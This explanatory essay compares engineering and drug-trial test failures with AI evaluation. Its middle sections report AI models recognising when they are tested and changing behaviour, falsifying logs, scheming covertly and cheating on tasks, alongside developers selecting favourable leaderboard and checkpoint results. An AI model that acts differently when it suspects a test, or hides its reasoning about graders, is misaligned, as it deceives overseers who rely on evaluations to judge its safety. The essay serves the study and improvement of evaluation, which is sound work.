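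Volkswagen blamed the high road emissions on technical faults and unusual driving conditions, and recalled cars to update their software. California's regulators retested the updated cars and found that emissions on the road were still high. Regulators refused to approve the company's next diesel models without an explanation, and in September 2015 Volkswagen admitted that its software recognised the laboratory test. The software turned the emission controls fully on only during the test, and in normal driving the cars emitted up to 40 times the standard, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. Yacobucci (2015), of the Congressional Research Service, reported that nearly half a million cars in the United States were affected.

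The laboratory measurements were accurate, but regulators wrongly inferred from them how the cars would behave on the road. Volkswagen at first treated the road results as unrepresentative, although the laboratory results did not represent normal driving.

### Europe's tests on the road

In Europe, the gap between laboratory and road emissions extended well beyond one company. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre reviewed the evidence in *Real Driving Emissions testing* (2023). Most of the older diesel cars it measured on the road emitted far more NOx than the laboratory limits of 180 or 80 milligrams per kilometre, and some emitted several grams. The centre's tests had shown the problem since 2012, three years before the Volkswagen scandal. A European Parliament inquiry blamed weak enforcement as well as weak test procedures.

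Since 1 September 2017, new models have had to pass a Real Driving Emissions test on public roads as well as a more realistic laboratory test. Road measurements are less precise, so the rules multiply the laboratory limit by a conformity factor. The factor was first 2.1, which allowed a diesel car with an 80-milligram limit to emit 168 milligrams on the road. It then fell to 1.43 (about 114 milligrams) and, in September 2023, to 1.1 (88 milligrams). Paris, Brussels and Madrid sued, arguing that the early factors unlawfully relaxed the limit. The EU's General Court agreed in 2018, but a higher court overturned the judgment in 2022 because the cities had no standing to sue.

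The Joint Research Centre has tested 117 cars on the road since 2015. About 90 of them had been approved under the new rules, and all of those met their road limits when driven in the conditions the rules define. This wasn't a controlled experiment, and exhaust technology was improving anyway. The centre also belongs to the body that proposed the rules. But diesel cars improved greatly, and the new test gave manufacturers a strong reason to make their emissions controls work on the road.

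Traffic, weather and route vary in a road test, so software that recognises the old laboratory schedule no longer helps a manufacturer. But the rules still limit temperature, altitude and driving style, and a manufacturer can tune a car to those limits. A car could also, in principle, detect a road test. Europe has therefore added other checks. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2016/646* (2016) called for closer supervision of manufacturers' emission-control strategies. Since January 2019, authorities have had to carry out yearly checks on cars already in circulation, and independent parties may run officially recognised tests, according to the European Commission's *Clean Mobility*. An independent tester can pick a car and a day for which the manufacturer has not prepared.

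### How often AI models recognise a test

When an AI model recognizes that it is being tested, researchers call this evaluation awareness. The term implies that the model distinguishes tests from ordinary use, but not necessarily that it is conscious. Researchers look for it in the reasoning a model writes before answering, in its replies when asked whether a conversation is a test, and in its internal activity.

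In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, reported that OpenAI's o3 model sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it was being tested for alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. These remarks affected how often it misbehaved. In a follow-up, OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya traced the pattern to an experimental part of o3's training, when OpenAI was rewarding the model for solving tasks and had not yet given it any safety training. During this period, the share of responses to alignment tests in which the model's reasoning mentioned such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the model had not trained on alignment tests. On capability tests, the share stayed at zero.

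A model's written reasoning can understate how often it recognises a test. In a test of whether the model would falsify logs, reasoning about graders and oversight fell from 54.9% of responses to 2.7% between the end of that training and release, while misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for the intended reasons or had only stopped writing down its reasoning about graders and oversight.

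Asking the model avoids that problem. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), a project with contributors from the UK AI Security Institute, gave 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which were which. It scored them by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The models scored from 0.76 to 0.89, and within each of the three commercial families the newest model scored highest.

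These scores depend on the method. The identity of the model that wrote the real-use transcripts explained about 11% of the variation in the ratings, and questions that worked well for one model worked poorly for another. Li and colleagues warn that such biases can be larger than the differences between models. They also measured only what models can do when asked, and models may do less unprompted.

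A third way to measure test recognition is to examine a model's internal activity. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that, in each of the six models studied, a simple statistical classifier could use this activity to separate test prompts from ordinary ones with an AUROC above 0.7. Anthropic translated internal activity into text and found signs of test recognition in about 26% of problems from a programming benchmark and 16% of a test for destructive coding, but in under 1% of real conversations.

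Newer system cards show the problem growing. Anthropic examined Claude Mythos 5.2's internal activity during automated behavioural audits. In 43% of transcripts, the model treated the situation as a test and this recognition appeared to shape a substantive choice, compared with 32%, 35% and 36% for three earlier models. But cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much the recognition changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI also reported more signs of awareness of being tested in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra.

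### Whether recognition changes behaviour

The most direct comparison of tests with real use is *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026). It compared how well six OpenAI models respected warnings in a test and in similar situations from anonymised logs of Codex, the company's programming tool. Surprisingly, all six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The models' reasoning mentioned an evaluation in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs and 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

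The models' success seems to have depended more on what they thought the test was about than on whether they recognised it as a test. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly inferred that it was about respecting warnings, compared with 22.8% when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions planted in their input. The tests matched the real cases only approximately, so differences between the tasks may explain part of the gap.

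Experiments that change the cue but keep the task the same give better evidence that the cue causes the difference in behavior. Hsu and Arnesen ran one such experiment. Anthropic ran another on Claude Opus 4.6, and Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's description of it in *Claude Opus 4.6*. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the forum writer peralice (2026) ran a third on two other Anthropic models, using a task with an incentive to cheat.

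| Models | What the researchers changed | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models | Told the model that it was in an evaluation | No significant change |
| OpenAI models | Told the model the correct or an incorrect test objective | Success shifted substantially, in opposite directions |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Inhibited internal signs of test recognition | Modest increases in some misbehaviour; limited effects elsewhere |
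| Claude Fable 5.1 | Told the model that the task was part of a benchmark of its behaviour | Cheating fell from 57% to 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | As for Fable 5.1 | Cheating fell from 34% to 7% |

The Fable figures come from a couple of days' work on one task, and peralice calls them very tentative. The Opus result could mean that the model is more willing to assist misuse in reality than in tests, or that suspecting a test is part of how it spots misuse, in which case it would do the same with real users.

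Evidence that a model recognises a test does not prove that it behaves differently during the test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues that found models' statements about being tested had little effect on what they did. During o3's training, reasoning about graders and oversight increased, but the rate of misbehaviour showed no significant net change.

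A developer that relies on a test to show safety needs a reason to think that the system will behave the same way in use. For a wing, the reason is that metal cannot respond to the presence of a tester. This reason does not apply to an AI model that can distinguish tests from use, so the developer needs another. The developer also cannot correct the test score by a fixed amount, because the effect of recognising a test varies in size and direction across models and behaviours. At least one outside evaluator has declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

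### Restricting the safety claim

In *The Evaluation Differential*, Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026) propose restricting safety claims when a system's behaviour changes in response to cues of a test, whatever the mechanism. They define the evaluation differential (ED) as the rate of a behaviour in test-like conditions minus its rate in conditions that resemble ordinary use.

In their illustration, a model schemes (covertly pursues aims of its own) in 5% of tests, and its developer claims that it will do so in at most 10% of real use. Suppose other evidence puts the differential, the test rate minus the rate in use, at about −20 percentage points. The rate in use is then 5 − (−20), or about 25%, so the claim is false even though the test appeared to support it. Any differential below −5 points would make the claim false.

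Averaging more runs cannot reveal the differential. One model might misbehave in every test-like setting and never in ordinary ones, while another misbehaves half the time in both. If half the runs come from each setting, both models score 50%. Auditors have to measure the settings separately, then classify the claim:

| Class | Typical claim | What survives |
|---|---|---|
| ED-stable | The model can do a certain thing | The claim, for the conditions observed |
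| ED-degraded | The model does it in a certain share of real uses | A weaker claim, such as a one-sided limit if the direction of the shift is known |
| ED-inverted | The rate in use is below a threshold, but the differential implies that it is above | A claim about test conditions only |
| ED-undetermined | Any claim for which nobody can estimate the differential | A weakened claim, with a list of the evidence needed |

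To check whether a model behaves differently when tested, an auditor writes down the exact claim, then builds test-like and use-like versions of the same tasks. The auditor checks whether people and models can tell the versions apart, runs the same version of the model on both, and removes suspected cues that it is being tested one at a time. The auditor then publishes the original claim beside the restricted one.

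OpenAI and Apollo's training against scheming reduced a model's covert behaviour in tests. When the researchers suppressed the model's reasoning about being tested, covert behaviour rose again, so at least part of the improvement depended on that reasoning. Vishwarupe and colleagues therefore claim only that the training reduced covert behaviour under the reported test conditions. Its effect in ordinary use is still unknown.

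Vishwarupe and colleagues worked from public reports and made no new measurements. They acknowledge that an estimate holds only for the model version tested, that developers may train a model to pass known checks without removing the underlying sensitivity, and that some test tasks have no counterpart in ordinary use. They also worry that if the developer alone decides what ordinary use looks like, the audit may approve whatever the developer already wanted to claim.

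The use-like version is still a test. If the model detects this, it may behave the same way in both versions, and the differential will then look too small. OpenAI has warned that even simulations built from real conversations can have this problem, because a model may detect inconsistencies in the simulated tool responses.

### What could restore the premise

The nearest equivalent to putting portable instruments in a car is to measure the same behaviour in tests and in real use. If a model ignores warnings in 10% of 1,000 tests and 10% of 1,000 comparable real cases, the 95% margin on the difference is about 2.6 percentage points either way. This comparison would be useful for a common fault but would provide almost no information about one that occurs once in 10,000 uses. Before a first release, a developer also has data only from internal or limited use.

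Experiments that vary the signs of a test can help earlier. If a model behaves the same when researchers strengthen, weaken or remove these signs, that is some evidence that it will behave the same in use. The OpenAI experiment suggests that researchers must also vary what the model thinks the test measures, since announcing a test changed little by itself. Inhibiting the model's internal signs of recognizing a test works only if researchers find the right ones. According to Mowshowitz, doing this in Opus 4.6 reduced what the model wrote about being tested but had less effect on recognition it did not express.

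Developers can also try to make tests indistinguishable from use. If a model asked to tell the two apart scored an AUROC near 0.5, that would be good evidence of success, provided it answered honestly. Li and colleagues say nobody has tested whether models do. Developers would need to repeat the work for each new model, because it may recognize tests that earlier models did not.

Outsiders need enough access to check these comparisons. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot that the research organisation Transluce agreed to in November 2026. The pilot, inside OpenAI, was to examine how well the company's alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and the exploitation of flawed scoring. Like the independent road tests of cars, such a review is most valuable if the assessors, rather than the developer, choose which conditions to compare.

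## How favourable results get selected and how regulators prevent it

A regulator who sees only some of the test results can reach the wrong conclusion about a system, even if it behaves the same way in tests and in use and its testers record every result accurately. The applicant usually decides which tests to run, when to stop and what to submit. These choices can make an unsafe design look safe, sometimes without the applicant intending it.

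### How an unsafe design gets a pass

Suppose an unsafe design has a 20% chance of passing a test by luck. If the applicant runs the test once, the design will fail 80% of the time. If the applicant runs it five times, the chance that the design fails all five is 0.8^5, or about 33%. The applicant therefore has about a 67% chance of getting at least one pass, which it can submit without reporting the other runs.

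Suppose a sound design passes a run 95% of the time and an unsafe one 20% of the time. A pass in a single planned run is then 4.75 times as likely from a sound design as from an unsafe one (0.95 / 0.20), so a regulator who began with even odds can be 83% confident that the design is sound. If the applicant would have submitted any pass out of five runs, a pass is only about 1.5 times as likely from a sound design, and the regulator's confidence should be 60%. If the regulator then learns that the other four runs failed, the full set of results is about 14,000 times as likely from an unsafe design as from a sound one.

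An applicant can also keep testing until the design passes and then stop, which takes five runs on average at a 20% pass rate. Drug makers have retested failed samples this way, a practice at issue in a 1993 US court case against Barr Laboratories. A subtler form occurs when a researcher checks the data as they accumulate and stops as soon as the result is statistically significant. If there is no real effect, ten checks at the usual 5% threshold will produce a false positive about 19% of the time.

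Choosing among versions or laboratories has a similar effect on scores. Suppose an applicant sends identical specimens to several laboratories, each of which measures strength with a standard error of 10 points, and submits the highest figure. Even if every laboratory works honestly, that figure will probably be higher than the specimens' true strength.

| Attempts | Chance that the unsafe design passes at least once | Average error in the best of several equally good scores |
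|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0 points |
| 2 | 36% | 6 points |
| 5 | 67% | 12 points |
| 10 | 89% | 15 points |
| 27 | 99.8% | 20 points |

An applicant can also narrow the claim after seeing the results. If the unsafe design undergoes one run in each of 20 conditions, it will pass in about four of them by luck. The applicant can then claim safety in only those four, where the design has a perfect record. Regulators issue certificates limited to the tested envelope, but the limits need a better justification than where the passes happened to fall. Deciding afterwards which runs were valid can bias the evidence in the same way, so it matters how an evaluator such as the research organisation METR counts runs in which an AI model cheated.

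Finally, the applicant can adjust the design until it passes a test whose details it knows. This is harder to judge because engineers are supposed to fix designs that fail. In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US body funded by car insurers, introduced a crash test in which the front corner on the driver's side hits a barrier. Manufacturers strengthened their cars, and many earned good ratings. In 2016 the institute ran the same test on the passenger's side of seven small sport utility vehicles with good driver's-side ratings, and only one did equally well. The changes had made drivers safer, but for six of the seven models the good rating did not hold for the front of the car as a whole.

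### Antidepressants in the journals and at the FDA

Researchers can seldom measure selection, because they don't have the results that were left out. Antidepressants are an exception. A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States has to give the FDA the results of all its mid- and late-stage trials, so researchers can compare the agency's reviews with what the medical journals published. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (2008), by Erick Turner and colleagues, made that comparison for 74 trials of 12 drugs, with 12,564 patients.

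| FDA's reading of the trial | Published in agreement with the FDA | Published as if positive | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive (38 trials) | 37 | – | 1 |
| Negative or questionable (36 trials) | 3 | 11 | 22 |

The FDA judged 51% of the trials to be positive. In the journals, 48 of the 51 published trials (94%) appeared positive. The published effect of the drugs was 32% larger overall than the effect in the FDA's data, and 11% to 69% larger for individual drugs.

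The 22 missing trials are a case of reporting only passes. The 11 that changed from negative to positive are closer to narrowing the claim, since a trial that failed on its main question can still have a favourable result to emphasise. The comparison could not establish whether companies had not submitted the papers or journals had rejected them.

Some trials that never had an article of their own were published in articles that pooled several trials. *Hiding negative trials by pooling them* found 23 such trials among the 74, and another nine that had not appeared anywhere. Pooling is a legitimate way to get more precise estimates, but only 12% of the pooled articles examined the original question of whether the drug worked better than a placebo. One negative trial contributed to 44 articles, so a reader could find it cited many times and never learn that it had failed.

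The FDA had the full record and approved the drugs anyway. It normally looks for two convincing trials and sets no fixed limit on failures. Vilazodone, which it approved in 2011, had two positive trials and five negative ones. An ineffective drug with a 2.5% chance of a favourable result in each trial will succeed in both of two trials about once in 1,600 attempts, but in at least two of seven about once in 83. That is still unlikely, and some of the failures had possible explanations other than an ineffective drug. Most of the failed vilazodone trials tested doses other than the 40 milligrams that succeeded. Three also included an established antidepressant, so a reviewer could check whether that drug had worked in the same trial. The FDA's reviewers could weigh such explanations, but doctors who relied on the journals could not, because the companies had published both positive trials and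 none of the negative ones.

### The flights that NASA left out

The results missing from the antidepressant literature were mostly failures. NASA and its contractor instead left out successful results before the space shuttle Challenger broke up on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven.

Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets. On some earlier flights, hot gas had eroded the rings or blown past them. The night before the launch, with very cold weather forecast, managers and engineers from NASA and Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, discussed whether cold made this damage more likely. According to the Presidential Commission that investigated the accident, they compared temperatures only for flights with ring damage. These ranged from 53 to 75°F with no obvious pattern, which seemed to show that temperature didn't matter.

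The commission then added the undamaged flights. Three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above had shown damage, compared with all four at 63°F or below. If the seven damaged flights were randomly distributed among the 24, the chance that they would include the four coldest would be about 1 in 300. That figure somewhat overstates the evidence for a temperature effect, because the commission chose its dividing line after seeing the data. But Thiokol also had bench tests from 1985 suggesting that the O-rings sealed less well in the cold. When engineers moved the metal surfaces apart, an O-ring at 100°F stayed in contact. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes. The joint temperature at the Challenger launch was about 31°F, far lower than on any earlier flight.

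Leaving out the successful flights had therefore hidden a danger. The failures alone show what they have in common, but nobody can tell whether cold contributes to them without knowing how often cold flights went well. An AI developer has the same problem if it studies only the conversations in which its model misbehaved.

NASA's standard for acceptable damage had also moved. Engineers had not originally expected any erosion, but after it appeared, they set limits based on how much a ring could erode and still seal. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project, agreed with a commissioner that the criteria for flight had loosened as the damage increased. In some reviews the margin was thin. The largest erosion predicted for a joint between booster segments was 0.090 inches, and tests up to that time had shown that a ring could seal after losing 0.095. In April 1985, a ring in a different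 joint, at the nozzle, lost 0.171 inches and never sealed. NASA put a formal constraint on further launches, and Mulloy waived it for every flight that followed.

### Private versions on a chatbot leaderboard

The best-documented case of selection in AI involves Chatbot Arena, a website whose ranking developers use mainly for publicity. Visitors type a request, receive answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site uses a statistical method to turn the votes into a score for each model.

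Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined about two million of these contests. They found that some developers tested several private versions of a model at once and published only the score of the version they preferred. Meta tested 27 private versions on the main leaderboard in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, and another 16 on a leaderboard for models that handle images. Google tested ten. Singh and colleagues saw none from academic laboratories.

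To measure the benefit of testing several versions and keeping the best score, researchers submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1052 and 1069. Four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. In a simulation, testing ten versions could raise the best score by about 100 points, though the researchers elsewhere report a gain of about 50 points from 20 versions.

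In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena disputed much of this. It objected that the size of the simulated gain depended on a spread of scores that the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. LMArena estimated that a developer who tested 50 versions with 3,000 votes would gain about 11 points, and that this gain would shrink to nothing as new votes arrived. It added that the identical copies' scores had overlapping margins of error. It also denied having a secret policy, citing the rules on unreleased models it had published in March 2024, and said that any developer could submit as many versions as capacity allowed. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticised, and LMArena was defending its own product.

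The estimates differ so much because they measure different things. If all the versions are equally good, the best score is too high only because of chance in the voting. The identical copies had margins of error of about 20 points either way, or a standard error of about 10, so the best of 27 such copies would score about 20 points too high. With more votes, this excess falls towards LMArena's estimate. Ten versions could produce a gain of 100 points only if they differed far more than chance allows, and then the winner probably is better at pleasing Arena's voters.

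LMArena argues that finding the best version benefits everyone. That is true if users then get that version and want what Arena's voters want. Singh and colleagues noted that nothing guaranteed the public could use the version on the leaderboard. Meta's leaderboard entry for Llama 4 was an experimental version tuned for conversation, and the version it released did much worse. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the *Financial Times* that Llama 4's benchmark results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, as reported in The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*.

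Singh and colleagues recommended that the platform permanently publish every score, including those of private versions, and limit how many versions a developer may test at once, perhaps to three. The platform adopted neither recommendation. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, updated in April 2026, still allows developers to test multiple private versions, withdraw them and receive the results in confidence. But a privately tested model's score is now labelled "preliminary" until enough people have voted on the model after its release. In 2025, the platform had planned this label only for developers who tested more than ten versions in parallel. Nobody can now stop a test of a public model once it has begun, and developers who preview a model on the site must confirm in writing that it is identical to the one they will release.

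Fresh votes are a good way to correct for luck, because the winning version is scored again from scratch. They don't help if a developer has used private tests to learn what Arena's voters like, since the new voters will probably like the same things. Outsiders also still can't see how many versions a developer tried.

### Checkpoints chosen by their safety evaluations

Selecting a checkpoint by its safety results creates a more serious problem. In a forum discussion of the system card for Anthropic's Claude 4 models, a critic argued that if a company runs the same evaluations on many checkpoints, uses the results to guide training and releases a model once enough of them look good, the released model is bound to pass. A safe model would pass, but so would one that had learned to behave well only in situations like the tests, or one that was deceiving its testers.

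If an unsafe checkpoint has a 20% chance of passing, a developer that picks the best of ten has an 89% chance of finding one that passes, even if all ten are unsafe. If the developer instead trains the model in response to each failure, the pass rate on those tests can approach 100%, and a pass then provides almost no evidence about how the model behaves elsewhere. The training may have fixed the underlying cause or only the failures the tests revealed, as when carmakers reinforced only the side of the car that was tested.

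Members of the Anthropic team who had worked on the assessment denied this. They said that they had not worked hard to make the model pass, and that when they had used one evaluation heavily in training, they gave more weight to others. They also said that they had varied their tests during the assessment instead of using a fixed set, and had looked at early checkpoints, in which a deceptive model would probably have slipped up at some point. In their view, the assessment was never a safety case, because the decision to release the model rested on its limited capabilities. But they acknowledged that they had not set any evaluations aside until the end, and that training a model until skilled testers could no longer make it misbehave would raise much the same concern.

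The reply about early checkpoints is strong if the developer reports their results. Unlike a single score for the final checkpoint, a series of results from training shows whether a problem faded gradually across many kinds of test or disappeared from one test just after the developer trained against it.

### Plans fixed in advance

The simplest defence is for the applicant to commit to a test plan before seeing any results. A useful plan specifies the exact version under test, the number of runs, the conditions, the result that counts as a pass, the faults that would make a run invalid, and what will happen after a failure. If the plan allows only one run, an unsafe design that passes 20% of the time has a 20% chance of passing, and the applicant can't raise that chance by choosing which results to report.

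In medicine, registration makes such plans public. Leading journals began requiring companies to register trials in 2005, and a 2007 US law required them to report results. In a follow-up to the 2008 comparison, Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) looked at 30 trials of four newer antidepressants, including vilazodone. Journals had reported 47% of the negative trials in line with the FDA's findings, compared with 11% for the older drugs. The published effect was still too large, at 0.29 on a standard scale compared with 0.24 in the FDA's data, but the gap was half that for the older drugs.

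Registration may not fully explain the improvement, because there were only 15 negative trials and the newer trials were also about three times as large. Turner and colleagues list registry numbers for eight of the negative trials, and all eight were published in journals. Only one of the seven without a number was published. This suggests that registration helped, but the unregistered trials were probably older, and companies' habits may have changed in the meantime.

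Registration also failed to prevent misreporting. Two of the eight registered trials, both of the drug desvenlafaxine, appeared together in a single article that reported a statistically significant benefit, although the FDA had judged each trial negative. The plans were on file, but nobody had made the article follow them. Ben Goldacre and colleagues at Oxford compared 67 trials in five leading medical journals with their registered plans, and wrote to the journals about 58 that had misreported their outcomes. To prevent this, someone has to check the report against the plan and be able to act on a mismatch.

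A test planned in advance can still be badly designed. GS Yuasa could have registered its nail test on the 787 battery beforehand and still left out the ground wire. If a test reveals a hazard that nobody foresaw, engineers should investigate it, and they can report those findings separately from the planned result.

### Duties to disclose

Regulators can also require applicants to submit all relevant evidence. Section 314.50 of the FDA's rules requires a new drug application to contain reports of all investigations that the applicant sponsored and any other pertinent information it has obtained from any source, according to the eCFR. For high-risk medical devices, section 814.20 similarly requires the applicant to identify and discuss any other relevant data that it knows about or reasonably should know about, and to list published reports whether they are favourable or not. The "reasonably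 should know" wording is valuable because an applicant can't avoid the duty by not reading the literature.

Under the device rules in the Code of Federal Regulations (1996), an omission could also count as a false statement of material fact if it would lead a reasonable person to a particular conclusion about safety or effectiveness, even if the applicant did not intend to mislead. Submitting one pass and omitting four failures would fit that description. The FDA's *PMA Application Contents*, which describes applications for these devices, says that applicants must identify every investigation they carried out under the agency's permission for trials of unapproved devices. The FDA can check that list against its own records because it gave the permission.

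Aviation had no equally explicit duty until Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020, after the two 737 MAX crashes. The following month, in an agreement with federal prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group that decided what training pilots needed, by not disclosing that MCAS could operate at much lower speeds than the group had been told. A jury later acquitted the one pilot who was charged. Under the act, an applicant for a transport airplane certificate must give the FAA "safety critical information". This includes the design details and failure modes of any system that can change the airplane's flight path without a command from the crew, failures the applicant expects to be hazardous or catastrophic, and the related safety assessments. The applicant must also report later changes.

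The act's provision on uncommanded systems is well drafted, because Boeing had rated unintended MCAS activation as only "major" and a duty limited to hazardous and catastrophic failures would not have covered it. But the act mainly covers descriptions and assessments of the design. It does not require applicants to submit every development test, even though these tests give them the most freedom to select favourable results.

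All these duties work only if companies keep records, and nobody could produce any for the other nail tests on the 787 battery. Disclosure duties also give companies a reason not to run a test that might go badly, since they can't be made to hand over a result they never obtained. Regulators therefore need the power to order tests as well as to demand reports. Disclosure to a regulator also doesn't inform anyone else. The FDA had all 74 antidepressant trials, while doctors were reading a literature in which almost every trial was reported as a success.

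### Witnesses and hidden tests

For official certification tests, FAA engineers or people authorised by the agency review the test plan, check that the specimen matches its drawings and often watch the test. A witness makes it much harder to discard a failed run or substitute a stronger specimen. Private rehearsals can still help an applicant choose the strongest specimen or learn which adjustments get the design through. They don't improve the odds if the design stays the same and luck alone decides the outcome. A design with a 20% chance of passing still has a 20% chance in front of the witness, however often it has failed before.

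A witness sees only the tests they are invited to. Many of the people the FAA authorises work for the applicant, so they know the product well but depend on the company for their careers. The 2020 act made it unlawful for managers to interfere with these employees' work. The ban addresses open pressure better than it addresses an employee's own wish for the project to succeed.

Hidden tests address tuning by keeping some cases secret until the design is final, so the applicant has nothing specific to adjust to. In an AI example described by Anthropic, automated systems developed methods to correct ten kinds of misbehaviour in language models, using several safety benchmarks as a guide. The researchers then tried the strongest methods on a benchmark not used in that work, as well as on longer conversations and larger models. The improvements carried over, which is much better evidence than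 a high score on the original benchmarks.

A hidden test becomes less reliable with repeated use. A developer who fails it, changes the model and tries again learns something about the test from each result, even if the tester reveals only "pass" or "fail". An unsafe model with an independent 20% chance of passing each attempt also has a 67% chance of passing at least once in five. A tester can limit the number of attempts or, at greater expense, write new cases for each one.

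Secrecy also prevents outsiders from finding out whether the test cases contain errors or favour one company's style. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) discusses the risks of relying on private evaluators, which assess language models while hiding some or all of the process. Applicants also have a fair claim to know what standard they must meet. A regulator can publish the method, the range of conditions and the pass mark in advance, keep only the individual cases secret, and publish those once it has retired them.

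### Searching for counter-evidence

All these safeguards concern results that somebody has already planned or obtained. They do not make anyone look for reasons why a system might be unsafe. The British Ministry of Defence tried to do that in the 2007 issue of Defence Standard 00-56, its requirements for managing safety. The standard called for people to challenge the evidence and arguments in a safety case throughout the system's life and to try to refute them. It used the term counter-evidence for anything that could undermine an argument already accepted. Contractors were to search for, record, analyse and act on counter-evidence, and to document in the safety case how they did so.

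An earlier safety case showed the need for such a rule. On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. In an official review published in 2009, the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave concluded that fuel had probably leaked and ignited on a hot air duct. BAE Systems had prepared a safety case for the Nimrod between 2001 and 2005, which should have identified this danger but did not assess it properly.

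Haddon-Cave found that the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for some 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. That service record was evidence of safety, but it could not rule out a rare fire. BAE Systems had left more than 40% of the hazards "open" and more than 30% "unclassified", and had not made this clear to its customer when it presented the work as complete. QinetiQ, which was supposed to provide independent advice, had supported the result without examining it properly. Haddon-Cave suggested calling safety cases "risk cases" instead.

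Nancy Leveson took this criticism further in a 2011 paper on the use of safety cases in regulation. People who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to notice supporting evidence and explain away the rest, which psychologists call confirmation bias. She argued that engineers should instead try to show that the system is unsafe, as a good hazard analysis does. Defenders of safety cases answer that a written argument at least gives critics something definite to challenge. The Nimrod safety case supports both sides, because Haddon-Cave could identify its faults by reading it, but the people responsible for reviewing it had not done so in time.

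In Assurance 2.0, their 2020 method for building safety cases, Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby accept much of Leveson's diagnosis. Anyone who doubts a step in the argument can add the doubt to the case as a "defeater". The developer can then refute the doubt with evidence, change the design or the argument, or leave it in place and justify accepting the remaining risk. A reviewer can also build a counter-case, a full argument that the system is unsafe. Bloomfield and Rushby want developers to judge evidence by how much better it fits the safety claim than the opposite claim. By that measure, the single planned pass at the start of this section is much stronger evidence than the best of five.

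For the 787 battery, a defeater might have been that the nail test had no ground wire, and current through the battery's case could heat other cells. To refute this, GS Yuasa would have had to add the wire and test again, because its earlier pass came from a test without one.

The method still depends on someone thinking of the doubt and having the time and independence to pursue it. Boeing's engineers might not have thought of the ground wire either. A junior colleague of the people who wrote the safety case is unlikely to write a very hostile counter-case, so a regulator might do better to pay an outsider.

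An organisation can also close a recorded doubt without resolving it. By December 1985, NASA had been tracking erosion of the shuttle's O-rings as an open problem for months. Thiokol asked NASA to close the problem, although Thiokol's engineers were still working on a solution. When the Presidential Commission asked Brian Russell of Thiokol why, he answered, "Because I was asked to do it." Mulloy testified that he had rejected the request, but on 23 January 1986 NASA staff mistakenly marked the problem as closed, so it did not come up as an open constraint in the readiness review for Challenger, which launched five days later.

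## Applying one standard to favourable and unfavourable results

NASA's staff closed the O-ring problem by mistake, but organisations also deliberately set unfavourable results aside and give technical reasons for doing so. When a design fails a test, its engineers look for faults in the rig, the specimen and the procedure, but they usually don't do this when it passes. Their objections to the failed test may all be sound, but might also apply to the tests that the design passed.

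A symmetric evidence rule is meant to prevent this by requiring people to admit, reject and re-examine results using the same criteria, whether the results are favourable or unfavourable. This requirement could mean four things.

| Symmetry | What it asks of applicants and regulators | Can a rule require it? |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Report every relevant result, on the same terms | Yes |
| Representativeness | Ask the same questions about how far the test resembles real use | Yes |
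| Scrutiny and retesting | Look for errors and repeat tests by the same procedure | Yes |
| Weight | Let a pass and a failure move the decision equally far | No |

The first three concern conduct, so an outsider can check them against the record. If a regulator disregards a failure because the model was too small, for example, the outsider can check whether the regulator credited passes from models of the same size. But the weight of a result depends on how often safe and unsafe systems produce it, which no rule can change.

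### How doubt about a rig affects a pass and a failure

Suppose a safe system passes a test 95% of the time and an unsafe one passes 40% of the time. A pass is then about 2.4 times as likely from a safe system (0.95/0.40), and a failure is 12 times as likely from an unsafe one (0.60/0.05). A regulator who began with even odds should be about 70% confident that the system is safe after a pass, and 92% confident that it is unsafe after a failure. The two results would carry equal weight only if safe systems passed exactly as often as unsafe ones failed.

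Now suppose there is a 50% chance that the rig is uninformative and its results are coin tosses. A safe system then passes 72.5% of the time (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.5) and an unsafe one 45%. A pass is now only 1.6 times as likely from a safe system as from an unsafe one, and a failure is 2.0 times as likely from an unsafe system as from a safe one.

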